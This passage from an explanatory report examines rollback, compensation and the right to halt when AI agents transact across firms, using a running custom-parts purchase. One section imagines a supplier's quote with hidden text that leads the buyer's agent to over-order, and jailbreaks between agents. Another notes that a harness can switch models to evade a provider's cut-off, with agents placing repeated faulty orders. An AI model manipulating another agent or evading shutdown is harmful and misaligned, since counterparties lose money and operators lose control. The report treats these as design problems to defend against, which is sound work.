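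A single mistake is acceptable with a misdirected chat message but less so with a first order of custom parts, where a failed cancellation can waste 6,000 euros.

GoEX can undo database changes in two ways. It can run a reverse operation written by the model, or it can hold the transaction open until the user approves it. The second method is reliable because the database does the undoing, but other users may have to wait, which is the problem sagas were meant to solve. For files, GoEX can use Git to restore earlier versions. Patil and colleagues released working code but no measurements, so their work doesn't show how often a model writes a correct reversal.

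*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to groups of agents. In its travel example, a language model drafts an itinerary and the user approves it. The system then books each flight, hotel and train as a separate step with its own cancellation. It stores the bookings, a log of every operation with the reasons for it, and the dependencies between operations. It keeps these records outside the model's context, which is the text the model can see while it works. Separate validation agents, each with a very short context, check the results against the user's constraints.

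Chang and Geng tested two scheduling puzzles in March 2025, each with and without a disruption, on Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1. In one, friends have to collect guests from an airport, run errands and reach a wedding by 3 pm. At 1 pm an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new schedule sent a driver to the airport although he had already arrived there at 12:40, and it got the guests to the wedding at 3:55. Claude 3.7's schedule mentioned the accident but left the driving time unchanged. In the other puzzle, after a flight was delayed, Claude 3.7's schedule allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home.

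DeepSeek R1's mistake would be especially harmful during a rollback, because compensation has to start from what actually happened. An agent that loses track of a truck booking won't cancel it. Chang and Geng address this with a log that agents can add to but not rewrite.

The SagaLLM paper offers weaker evidence that the whole system works. It presents individual schedules instead of success rates, and nobody made a real booking. It also claims that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet o1 produced a feasible plan that agrees with SagaLLM's own formula. The drive takes 40 minutes and 10 had passed, so the formula gives a new total of 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. The paper criticizes o1 for not first establishing whether the car had already passed the accident. The four models tested are also old enough that their mistakes are weak evidence about current models.

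### Compensation in ordinary code

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to write the workflow's code, choose the compensations and fill in their inputs. Any of these steps can go wrong while the system is trying to recover. The paper's own system, RAC, uses ordinary code to carry out the rollback, and developers can add it to an existing agent without changing the agent's code.

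1. RAC records every tool call in a log before the call runs, and updates the entry when the call ends.
2. If a call fails because of a temporary error, RAC tries it again after a pause.
3. If that doesn't help, a language model looks for another tool that could do the job.
4. If that fails too, RAC uses the log to work out which calls depended on which. It then compensates for them, dependent calls first, and takes inputs such as a confirmation number from the original results.
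5. RAC adds a report of the rollback to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

RAC checks a tool's MCP definition first, and then the developer's settings, to find which tool reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". It queries a language model only if neither source identifies one. If a supplier named its cancellation function in the MCP definition, its customers' agents would not have to guess.

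Perera and colleagues tested RAC on τ²-bench and REALM-Bench, two sets of simulated tasks, after adding faults and some tasks with no solution. They report that on complex problems it was from 1.5 to more than 8 times better than recovery by a language model in both time and model usage. Because the tools were simulated, the tests don't show whether a real carrier would accept the cancellation.

Two of RAC's rules would be risky in a purchase. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If nobody had registered a compensation for starting the saw, RAC would handle that step like a price enquiry and report a complete rollback, despite 6,000 euros of wasted metal and machine time. In the published algorithm, a compensation that fails also ends the rollback with an error message. If the saw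 did not respond, the truck would stay booked until a person intervened.

For compensations stuck in this way, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested preparing a second version that reaches the same result differently, or letting a programmer repair the first. Waiting for the repair causes little harm in a database, because the waiting saga holds no locks. In the purchase, however, the carrier's free hour keeps running while the programmer works.

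### STRATUS and the rule of no action without an undo

STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services, has the opposite default to RAC and does not allow agents to take actions that can't be undone (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It converts some destructive actions into reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, and rejects those it can't convert.

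STRATUS has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing unsuccessful repairs. It measures the severity of a failure as

*severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines*

where the weights *w* are positive numbers. Before a repair, the repair agent records the system's state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the recorded changes one by one, starting with the latest.

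In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repair raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS keeps the result. In another, a faulty repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Every repair therefore ends with a severity no higher than at its start, so no series of repairs can leave the system worse than when the failure was found. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression.

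The guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing an action restores the recorded state exactly. These assumptions are realistic for much of a cloud service, where the management software can return a component to a recorded configuration, but neither holds for the purchase, because four firms act at once and cut metal cannot be restored. Chen and colleagues concede that external interactions may need more sophisticated compensation.

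STRATUS succeeded in repairing failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks for operating cloud services, in tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends safety properties that allow agents' actions to be rolled back, but cites only STRATUS in support. Like the results for SagaLLM and RAC, the STRATUS figures come from benchmarks, not a deployed system.

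Other designs let agents work at the same time. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) uses locks to protect shared resources and a graph of which steps used the results of others. When a step fails, the system rolls back or replans only the steps that depend on it. The buyer could use this within its own firm, but a supplier is unlikely to let a customer's agent lock its stock records.

### Rollback as one decision among several

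Tallam's five-plane architecture uses rollback when an agent has already committed an effect. A central reasoning plane makes the decision. The other four planes, which cover the network, identities, endpoints and data, carry it out with the company's existing controls, and one record links the decision to what each plane did. After a faulty order, for example, the data plane could correct the buyer's stock record while the identity plane withdrew the agent's permission to order. In Tallam's tests, the decision engine took less than ten microseconds to decide. That time does not include the rollback itself, which for a truck booking takes as long as the carrier needs to answer.

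Few researchers have worked on rollback for agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and other records between sessions. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" in handling these records, and finds far more work on storing and retrieving them than on repairing them. The paper describes its collection as a scoped map of the field, not a complete census. The works come from research archives, so they are weak evidence about commercial workflow software, some of which has offered saga-like compensation for years.

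### Compensations that nobody has tested

Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted the code for each compensation stored safely by the time its step was complete, because the system might need it after a crash. An agent that asks a language model for a compensation only after the failure must rely on new, untested code under time pressure.

Patil and colleagues reduce this risk by testing a reversal in an isolated container before using it on a database. Copying the whole database would take a lot of computing resources, so the language model writes a small imitation instead. But if the reversal relies on a wrong assumption about the database, the imitation may contain the same error, and the faulty reversal would then pass the test.

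*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes testing every plan, including its compensations, before an agent may suggest it. One technique is property-based testing, in which a program generates many random cases and checks that a rule holds in each. For the purchase, the rule could be that placing and cancelling an order leaves the totals of money and metal unchanged, apart from known fees. A person can write this rule once, without knowing which orders the agent will place.

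Even a good test of this kind checks only the firm's own model of its counterparty. If the carrier shortened its free cancellation period to 30 minutes yesterday, a test based on the old terms will still pass. Only a test booking with the real carrier would reveal the change.

### What the agent remembers after a rollback

Suppose the buyer's agent has noted that its parts will arrive on Thursday, and the supplier then cancels the order. The buyer's order database shows the cancellation, but the agent's note may remain, and the agent may schedule production for Thursday with parts that will not arrive. Ding and colleagues explain that such notes are hard to remove because an agent may have copied the fact into a summary, which survives when the system deletes the original. They add that an old summary can override newer evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher.

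Erasing everything the agent has recorded since the last save-point would be a mistake too. The agent would lose the record that it misread the drawing and could order the wrong parts again. It would also lose the task identifier it needs to check whether the supplier really stopped. An attacker who could alter the save-point would control the information the agent relied on after the rollback.

It is better for an agent to keep its memory of the order and add that the firms cancelled it, the parts are not coming, and the cause was a misread drawing. RAC's report adds this kind of record to the agent's current context. In an example from Perera and colleagues, a customer wants to change a flight and a hotel. If the hotel change fails, RAC reverses the flight change, and the next agent in the workflow reads the report and doesn't charge a change fee.

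Each note and summary in long-term memory should carry the identifier of the order it came from, so that the buyer's system can find and correct all of them after a rollback. Ding and colleagues have published a pilot protocol that scores memory systems on such repairs as well as on the quality of their answers. The pilot illustrates that current memory software does not expose some of the information this requires.

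### Restarts that lead to different decisions

Forward recovery works best if a program makes the same decisions when it runs again, but a language model may make different ones even from an identical save-point. If an agent made five decisions after its last save-point and has an independent 95% chance of repeating each one, the chance that it repeats all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

In the other 23% of cases, the supplier's agent might book a different carrier after the restart while the first booking still stands. An idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because the second carrier never received the first request. The supplier would pay for two trucks, or at least for a late cancellation.

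The supplier can avoid this by logging every model output and tool result. After a crash, its software reads back the logged decisions and calls the model only from the first step missing from the log. If a call to the carrier was under way when the crash happened, the software first asks the carrier whether it went through. Restarting this way also preserves mistakes. If the agent misread the drawing before the crash, the buyer has to go back to a point before the misreading and let the agent decide again.

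### Information that nobody can take back

To get a quote, the buyer's agent may send the supplier a confidential drawing and reveal how urgently the buyer needs the parts. Cancelling the order does not undo either disclosure. Garcia-Molina and Salem mention a missile launch as a step that may have no compensation. A letter is a milder case, because the sender can at least send a second one explaining the problem.

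GoEX restricts the agent's access to limit the damage from actions such as sending emails. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and gives the agent credentials only for that service. An agent asked to send a chat message would therefore have no access to the user's bank account, but it could still send the wrong message to the wrong person.

The buyer can ask the supplier to delete the drawing but can't check that the supplier has done so. It is safer to treat the disclosure as a pivot of its own and delay it. The buyer's agent could request first quotes using only the outer dimensions, material and quantity, then send the full drawing only to the supplier it chooses. Some parts are too complicated to price that way, so someone at the buyer has to decide, before the agent contacts any suppliers, which ones may see the drawing.

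## Rollback agreed in advance between firms

A saga is harder to undo when its steps belong to different firms. The buyer can't order the supplier's software to cancel the truck and has no right to check the supplier's records to see whether the saw has stopped. Compensation also costs money, such as the 360 euros for a late truck cancellation, and whoever would lose that money has a reason to refuse or delay. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of dealings between agents and businesses, describes the unresolved problem as preserving the dependencies between proposals, checks, authorisations and outcomes as these pass between organisations.

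Firms can agree on much of how rollback will work before they trade. The known designs all tie up stock, trucks or money until it is clear whether the purchase will go ahead. They differ mainly in who has to wait and for how long.

### Two-phase commit

In two-phase commit, no participant does its part until every participant has promised to do its own. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes the classic version, which has a single coordinator.

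1. The coordinator asks each firm to prepare.
2. A firm that can do its part makes a permanent record of this and answers "prepared". A firm that can't do its part aborts.
3. If all firms have answered "prepared", the coordinator tells them to commit. If an answer takes too long, it tells them to abort.

A firm can withdraw on its own until it answers "prepared". After that, it has to wait for the coordinator's decision. If the coordinator crashes after every firm has answered "prepared", the firms can't tell whether it decided to commit or abort. The metal, the truck and the 40,000 euros then stay locked until someone repairs the coordinator.

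Gray and Lamport's protocol uses 2*F* + 1 coordinators and keeps working if *F* of them fail, so three coordinators can survive one crash. But it assumes that a failed computer stops and never does anything incorrect, which is a strong assumption about another company's systems. Red Hat's *A New Transaction Protocol* gives two further reasons why such transactions are better suited to systems with a single owner. Firms refuse to let outsiders lock their data for long, because an attacker could use the locks to block everyone else. A participant can also drop out at any time, and its customers usually have no guarantee against this.

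### Try-confirm-cancel

Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, replace the lock with a reservation that expires automatically. The client asks each firm for a reservation and learns when it will expire. If all the reservations succeed, the client confirms them, and if one fails, it cancels the others. A firm that hears nothing before the expiry time releases its reservation, so the firms aren't blocked for long if the coordinating client crashes.

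Each firm bears the cost of holding its own reservation but can limit how long it waits. Pardon and Pautasso suggest that a firm could charge a fee for a longer reservation.

A late confirmation can still leave the transaction partly complete. If the supplier receives its confirmation in time but the payment provider's reservation has lapsed, the order stands but the payment does not go through. The coordinator then reports a conflict and can list which reservations it confirmed, and people have to reconcile the rest. The coordinator can make this less likely by abandoning the transaction when any reservation is close to expiring.

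### A 20-minute reservation with a fee

Suppose the supplier reserves the metal and a slot on the saw for 20 minutes instead of accepting the order immediately. If one in ten unused reservations makes it turn away another job that would have earned 600 euros, an unused reservation costs it 60 euros on average. The supplier therefore charges the buyer 60 euros if the reservation ends without confirmation, and nothing if the buyer confirms.

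1. At minute 0, the buyer's agent asks for the reservation. The supplier's agent reserves a truck with the carrier, and the payment provider reserves 40,000 euros.
2. Before minute 20, a person at the buyer checks the order against the drawing and the stock on the shelves, and confirms it.
3. The supplier confirms the truck and starts cutting at minute 30, as before.
4. If no confirmation arrives by minute 20, the supplier releases the saw and the truck, the payment provider releases the money, and the buyer owes 60 euros.

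The reservations for the truck and the money should run a little longer, say until minute 25. Otherwise, a confirmation that reaches the supplier at the last second would leave it no time to confirm the truck.

| What happens | Loss with an immediate order | Loss with a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| The order is correct and the buyer confirms it | 0 | 0 |
| The buyer finds an error at minute 10 and cancels | 0 | 60 euros |
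| The buyer finds an error at minute 10, but its cancellation only arrives at minute 45 | 6,000 euros | 60 euros |
| The order is correct, but the confirmation gets lost | 0 | 60 euros and a late delivery |
| The buyer finds an error at minute 45, after confirming | 6,000 euros | 6,000 euros |

The reservation helps most when a message fails to arrive, because an order now ends if no one confirms it. A person who checked the shelves would have confirmed none of the nine repeated orders, and the buyer would have paid 540 euros in fees instead of wasting 12,000 euros of metal and machine time. The scheme would not have helped if the faulty agent could confirm its own reservations. The fee also discourages customers from reserving capacity they don't intend to buy.

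### Escrow

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the supplier has met agreed conditions. Waiting costs both sides money. At 5% interest a year, tying up 40,000 euros for two weeks costs the buyer about 77 euros, and the supplier must pay for metal and labour before it receives anything.

The Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025, does this with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to match the value of a currency. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, holds the tokens. An operator can "capture" the money for the seller or "void" the hold and return the money to the buyer (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026, *Agentic Settlement Protocol*). Once the hold has expired, the buyer can reclaim the money without the operator, so it doesn't stay locked if the operator crashes. Refunds are possible for a limited time after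 capture.

The escrow and the supplier's reservation run on separate clocks. If the money returns to the buyer first, the supplier may commit to an order that nobody has paid for. If the reservation ends first, the buyer's money stays locked for a slot it no longer has. Mohammadkhani and colleagues therefore add an earlier deadline for the supplier's commitment:

*last commitment + M < end of the hold ≤ end of the reservation − δ*

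*M* is the longest time the payment system should need to complete a capture, and *δ* allows for differences between clocks. The suggested values are just under five minutes for *M* and 30 seconds for *δ*. If the supplier's reservation ends at minute 20, the hold must end by minute 19.5, and the supplier must commit before about minute 14.5. The buyer therefore has less than 15 of the 20 minutes to decide. If a capture still arrives too late, the operator pays the supplier, because it runs the system that caused the delay.

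Someone also has to establish that the seller has delivered. For custom orders, Mohammadkhani and colleagues propose releasing the money once the seller signs a statement that it has delivered. The buyer would have a set period, for example 72 hours, to challenge that statement before an arbiter. Any refund would come first from the seller's account and reserves, and only then from a pool that the operator maintains. Mohammadkhani and colleagues work for XDC AI, which would be the operator in their reference design, and their August 2026 draft contains no measured results.

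### Hashed time locks

Two firms can also exchange digital assets without relying on an operator. Suppose the supplier buys stored metal from a steel merchant, and a blockchain records who owns the metal. The method in Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, would work as follows if each step may take up to 12 hours:

1. The supplier picks a secret number and calculates its hash, a code from which nobody can work out the number. It locks its payment in a smart contract, which will pay the merchant if it receives the secret within 36 hours of the start.
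2. The merchant locks the ownership record in a second contract with the same hash. This contract will transfer the metal to the supplier if it receives the secret within 24 hours of the start.
3. The supplier sends the secret to the second contract and receives the metal. The secret is now public.
4. The merchant sends the secret to the first contract and receives the payment.

If the supplier never reveals the secret, both contracts return what they hold. The first contract runs 12 hours longer than the second, so the merchant still has time to collect the money if the supplier takes the metal at the last moment.

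The supplier risks the longer wait because it locks its payment first. If the merchant never responds, the payment is stuck for 36 hours. If the merchant locks the metal and the supplier then walks away, the metal is stuck for 12 hours. Either firm may want to walk away if prices change in the meantime. Xue and Herlihy call walking away for this reason a sore loser attack.

They propose that both sides deposit premiums first. Suppose the supplier deposits 150 euros and the merchant 100. If the merchant drops out after the supplier has locked its payment, the supplier receives the merchant's 100 euros. If the supplier drops out after the merchant has locked the metal, it loses its 150 euros but receives the merchant's 100, so it pays 50 euros net. A party can still drop out while the other's premium is locked, but that ties up much less money.

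This method suits the metal's ownership record but not the order for parts, because a smart contract can check a secret number but not whether a saw has cut the right shape. Chan and colleagues note that smart contracts in general need a reliable digital source for any fact about the physical world.

| Design | Who bears the waiting cost | What ends the wait if someone disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | Every firm that has promised | Repair of the coordinator |
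| Try-confirm-cancel | Each firm that holds a reservation, unless the buyer pays a fee | Each firm's own timer |
| Escrow | The buyer, and the supplier if it works before receiving payment | Expiry of the hold |
| Hashed time locks | Both parties, but mostly the one that locks first | The time limits of the two contracts |

### Compensation messages in the 2000s

Firms had a similar problem when they began connecting their systems through web services, programs that other firms' software can call over the internet. In June 2002, the standards body OASIS completed the Business Transaction Protocol (BTP) for transactions between businesses. Groups of software companies published two alternatives, WS-Transaction in August 2002 and WS-TXM a year later. According to a 2003 message on an OASIS mailing list, the relevant parts of all three overlapped heavily.

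The business-activity part of WS-Transaction became a separate standard, WS-BusinessActivity, which defines the messages between a coordinator and each participant. In OASIS's *Web Services Business Activity* (2006), a supplier that has finished its part sends "Completed". The coordinator must answer with "Close" to end the activity successfully or "Compensate" to have the supplier offset its work. After "Compensate", the supplier must reply "Compensated" or "Fail", and "Fail" means that the state of its work is undetermined. A2A's core operations include no equivalent exchange.

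WS-BusinessActivity also allows mixed outcomes. A buyer could have three suppliers make provisional offers, then close the cheapest and compensate the other two. But the standard defines no message for what a compensation costs or who pays for it, so the firms would also have needed a contract.

The WS-BusinessActivity messages worked between organisations, at least in a small test. *Strengths and Weaknesses of WS-BusinessActivity for Cross-Organizational SOA Applications* (Wenzel, Freudenstein and Nussbaumer, 2009) describes a simulation in which a student in Karlsruhe and an adviser at Carnegie Mellon University agree on a thesis proposal. When one of them cancelled, both sides' systems undid their changes. The student's edits had to be undone in reverse order, but the standard did not guarantee the order of compensations, so the experimenters had to redesign that part.

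The standard also did not define what participants should do if the coordinator disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues therefore advised firms to use the standard only with a coordinator in their own domain. Two trading firms can't both follow this advice if they share one coordinator. Wenzel and colleagues also proposed a helper program at each firm that would end the transaction in an orderly way after an agreed time.

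Evidence on uptake is patchy but suggests that few firms used these standards with their trading partners. In InfoQ's *Eric Newcomer on WS Transaction Standards*, Newcomer, who co-chaired the OASIS committee behind WS-BusinessActivity, calls BTP "basically dead on arrival" and says that almost no one implemented it. His committee was competing with BTP, but he was well placed to know. In January 2009, as OASIS members prepared to vote on version 1.2 of WS-BusinessActivity, the submission listed statements of use from IBM, Microsoft and Red Hat, according to McRae's *WS-BusinessActivity v1.2 Submitted for OASIS Standard*. All three sold software of this kind, so their statements are weak evidence of demand from manufacturers or carriers. The public review drew no comments, though the new version contained only minor changes.

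Competition between standards was probably one reason adoption was limited. In an October 2003 email that Little and Newcomer answered, Boris Lublinsky predicted no massive adoption until the industry agreed on a single protocol. Newcomer adds that customers asked for the specifications backed by IBM and Microsoft, and that a standard needs strong customer demand, a good technical solution and enough vendor investment at the same time. Atomikos' *Web service transactions* blames complexity and slowness, with eight or nine round trips needed to commit one transaction. Atomikos, where Pardon works, sells a rival product based on try-confirm-cancel.

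The idea survived in a simpler form when JBoss, a Red Hat software project, later reworked an old OASIS draft into a compensation model for newer web interfaces. A2A and MCP now belong to the same foundation, so a compensation message added there would face fewer competing standards than BTP did, but firms would still need a reason to use it.

### Reversing a trade after manipulation

Chan and colleagues treat rollback as a condition that firms can attach to a trade. People or agents then need a way to request it. In one of their examples, two users let their agents trade on condition that the transaction be reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent has jailbroken the other. Jailbreaking here means using crafted messages to get around the other agent's safeguards. The third party could be an automatic monitoring system.

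Suppose the supplier's quote contains hidden text that makes the buyer's agent order ten times as many parts as it needs. Under a rollback agreement, a third party would examine the messages and reverse the order. The firms would have to agree beforehand on who judges, which logs each must hand over, and how long they have to make a claim. The payment could stay in escrow for that period. They would also have to decide who pays for metal the supplier has already cut. It seems fair to charge the firm whose agent did the manipulation, here the supplier.

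Chan and colleagues think firms are likely to resist rollbacks because they create business uncertainty. An online merchant can't predict demand well if the share of reversed orders varies widely. If customers reversed exactly 10 of every 100 orders, the merchant could plan for 90, but if they might reverse anywhere from 0 to 20, it would need capacity for 100 orders and might be paid for only 80.

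Judging requests also takes human or AI labour. An hour of a reviewer's time is reasonable for a disputed order of 40,000 euros, but not for a box of screws. The firms could refund small claims automatically and review only the large ones, although that would make small false claims profitable.

Some actions, such as physical harm by a robot, can't be undone. Chan and colleagues suggest preventing these or remedying them by other means, such as compensation. This would apply to most of the purchase after minute 30.

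### Moral hazard and insurance

If rollback is easy to get, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to watch their agents, because whoever runs the rollback mechanism bears the cost of their mistakes. This is moral hazard, a familiar problem in insurance. Chan and colleagues propose treating it as insurers do, by offering rollback only to users who pay a premium, a deductible (a fixed first part of each loss) or a co-payment (a share of it).

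The size of these payments affects whether the buyer has a financial reason to check its orders. Suppose checking an order costs the buyer 10 euros, and one check in 400 prevents a wrong order that would waste 6,000 euros. Without insurance, checking saves an average of 15 euros per order, so it is worth doing. If the insurer covers the whole loss, the buyer still pays 10 euros for each check but saves nothing.

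With a deductible of 1,000 euros and a co-payment of 20% on the rest, the buyer pays 2,000 euros of each loss. The check then saves the buyer only 5 euros per order, so a buyer that considers only its own costs would still skip it. The buyer would have to bear more than 4,000 of the 6,000 euros for the check to save it more than it costs. An insurer could instead require the check as a condition of cover. Chan and colleagues raise the related question of whether access to rollback could depend on how reliable the agent is.

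They also see a possible role for governments if rollback benefits society more than it burdens the firms that must provide it. They cite as a precedent the US federal law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card transactions. They leave open when such intervention is necessary and how rollback would affect the economics of a business.

### Refund and dispute messages for agents

The newer protocols for agent commerce do more to record refunds than to let an agent obtain one. In the message formats of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a buyer can require that items be refundable and a cart can state a refund period in days, but AP2's mandates can't reverse a purchase. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) notes that AP2 also doesn't specify whether the product in the order matches what arrives, which many refund disputes are about.

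OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol includes an operation for cancelling a checkout. Its *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* has the merchant send ChatGPT a signed message with the complete order whenever the order changes after the sale. Documentation on pkg.go.dev for an implementation by the payment company SumUp lists the adjustments an order can contain, including refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes, each with a status such as "pending", "completed" or "failed".

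These messages update the buyer's side on the order but aren't requests for the merchant to act. In Stripe's *Handle orders from agents*, the customer cancels on the seller's website or through customer service, and the seller then starts a refund through its usual system. By default, Stripe captures the payment immediately after the purchase, but sellers can choose to capture it later.

x402, a protocol for paying per web request, is the least forgiving. Mohammadkhani and colleagues explain that a payment under its "exact" scheme can't be reversed, so a refund is simply a new payment in the other direction. An extension called x402r adds the escrow of the Commerce Payments Protocol, including refunds and a choice of arbiter for disputes. Final payments are reasonable for a price enquiry that costs a cent, but a buyer should not use them for 40,000 euros of custom parts without such an extension.

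### Card disputes

Card payments come closest to having the independent third party that Chan and colleagues describe. If a buyer disputes a charge with the bank that issued its card, the bank can reverse the payment and refund the buyer, which is called a chargeback. According to PayPal's developer documentation, the bank or card issuer decides the outcome, while PayPal only passes information and evidence between it and the merchant. A merchant may also receive an early warning, and it avoids the chargeback and the associated fees if it refunds the buyer within 20 hours and doesn't fulfil the order.

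A chargeback does not need the merchant's consent each time because the merchant accepted the rules when it began taking cards, and because the payment system can take the money back. The four firms could copy both features by naming a judge in their contract and leaving part of the payment in escrow. But a chargeback reverses only the payment. If the supplier has already cut the metal, it loses the 40,000 euros and still has parts nobody else wants, so the contract must also state when the buyer has to pay for them.

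## Who has the right to halt an interaction between firms

Merchants that take cards have agreed to chargebacks in advance, but the four firms in the purchase have no such agreement about halting it. The carrier can refuse a fifth identical booking because it has no contract for that truck yet, but it can't make the supplier stop sawing or hold back the buyer's money. It would need standing to do either, meaning a recognised right under a contract, law or protocol to have others honour its stop.

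### Who can see a fault and who can stop it

The table gives the usual position of each party that could halt part of a purchase. A contract can change most of these positions.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | Basis of its right | Liability for a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, such as the buyer | Its own orders, stock and drawings | Its agent's authority to place new orders | Its contract with the operator; the law of agency | Damages if it drops an order the supplier has accepted |
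| Operator | The agent's logs and tool calls | The agent itself | Control of the system; its service contract | Damages to its customer for the lost service |
| Model provider | Requests to the model | Model output, for one customer or for all | Its terms of use | Its terms usually set a low cap |
| Gateway or marketplace | Traffic and orders that pass through it | That traffic | Its rules for members | Damages if it breaks its own rules |
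| Credential issuer | The credential's status, sometimes each check | Acceptance of the agent by firms that check | Its contract with the credential's holder | Damages to the holder; others need their own contract |
| Payment provider | Payer, payee and amount | Payments that are not yet final | Its payment contract; payment law | Losses from the late payment |
| Injured third party | The harm and the traffic into its own systems | Access to its own systems; more with a court order | Property and tort law | Little for blocking its own systems; possibly damages for a wrongly granted court order |
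| Public authority | What firms report to it | Whatever a statute lets it order | Statute | Depends on the country, often none |

No party both understands the whole fault and controls the whole purchase. The buyer knows which parts it needs but can't stop the saw. The software company that operates the buyer's agent can end the agent's process but may never have seen the drawing.

An operator may also have the right to stop its agent but be unable to do so. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a company that sells data security software. Of those surveyed, 79% worked at organisations with no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

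A model provider may not be able to stop a faulty agent by cutting off its model. In USA Today, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to its tools and memory. If one provider cuts off the model, the harness can switch to another provider's model and carry on. The faulty agent would then keep placing orders, while the cut-off would interrupt every customer whose harness has no substitute model.

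The payment provider can protect the largest sum, but the law limits when it may stop a payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payer generally can't revoke a payment order once its provider has received it. The provider may not refuse an authorised order that meets all the conditions in its contract with the payer, unless another law forbids the payment. A buyer that wants its provider to hold a third identical transfer should therefore have the contract say so.

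### New orders and accepted orders

US agency law requires an agent to be a person, so an AI agent doesn't qualify, and a court is more likely to treat it as a tool through which the buyer acts. Under the rule on ostensible authority, a principal stays bound to anyone who has had no notice of a revocation, and this rule would probably apply by analogy.

Someone without the right to halt a transaction can still give notice of a problem. Apparent authority ends when the other side can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still authorized. If the carrier's dispatcher warns the supplier that the buyer's agent seems to be repeating itself, the supplier doesn't have to stop, but it will find it harder to argue later that it relied on the next order in good faith.

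Once the supplier has accepted an order, a buyer that cancels without a right to do so breaks the contract, even if the protocol reports the task as "canceled". Suppose the supplier expected a profit of 5,000 euros on the 40,000-euro order. If the buyer cancels at minute 45, the usual measure of damages is 11,000 euros (the lost profit plus the wasted 6,000 euros), less the value of the scrap and anything the supplier earns by using the saw for another job. Cancelling at minute 10 wastes no metal but could still cost the buyer 5,000 euros, unless the contract still allows free cancellation at that point.

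Under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), on which nearly all US states base their sales law, the supplier may then finish the parts or stop and sell the scrap, whichever is commercially reasonable. The buyer can't insist that the supplier stop if finishing would reduce the loss, for example because another customer would buy the parts.

Sales law also lets a party pause a deal. Under section 2-609 of the UCC, a party with reasonable grounds to doubt that the other side will perform may demand assurance in writing. Until it receives that assurance, it may suspend its own performance if this is commercially reasonable, except for work the other side has already paid for. If the other side doesn't answer within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, the law treats this as a refusal to perform. After a fifth identical order, the supplier could argue that it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the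 buyer will accept and pay for all five.

A 1980 UN convention applies instead to many international sales of goods, and its grounds for suspension are narrower. A party may suspend performance only if it becomes apparent that the other side will not perform a substantial part of its obligations, because of its conduct or a serious deficiency in its creditworthiness or ability to perform. The suspending party must give notice immediately and continue performing once it receives adequate assurance.

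A supplier that pauses without good grounds is late and owes damages. The legal deadlines suit people who write letters and are too long for firms whose agents place an order every four minutes. Those firms need a contract that sets the grounds for pausing in advance, such as three identical orders in an hour, and gives the buyer minutes to answer. These rights exist only between parties to the same contract, so the carrier can demand assurance from the supplier that hired it but not from the buyer.

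### Mistakes made by software

The buyer might try to avoid the orders by arguing that they were mistakes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts that two programs make without human review. Section 10 covers changes and errors in electronic messages between the parties.

The best-known rule in section 10 protects a human who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's software. The human can avoid the result if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The human must also notify the other side promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what was received, and not have benefited from it. The rule doesn't help the buyer, because its agent, not a human, made the mistake.

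Another rule in section 10 could help if the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an erroneous message that the procedure would have caught. Suppose the buyer and the supplier agree that both will compare every order with the last ten and query any duplicate. The buyer would have an argument for escaping the duplicates if it ran the check and the supplier didn't, but not if both skipped it. For all other errors, section 10 refers the parties to their contract and to the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely excuses a firm for an error that the other side had no reason to notice.

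The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the UN trade law commission UNCITRAL adopted in 2024, comes closer to the case of the repeated orders. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

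The supplier could rely on the buyer's first order because it looked normal. By the fifth, it arguably should have known something was wrong. The buyer would find it harder to show that it could not have expected its agent to act on a broken stock database. A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, but firms can copy the rule into their contracts now.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

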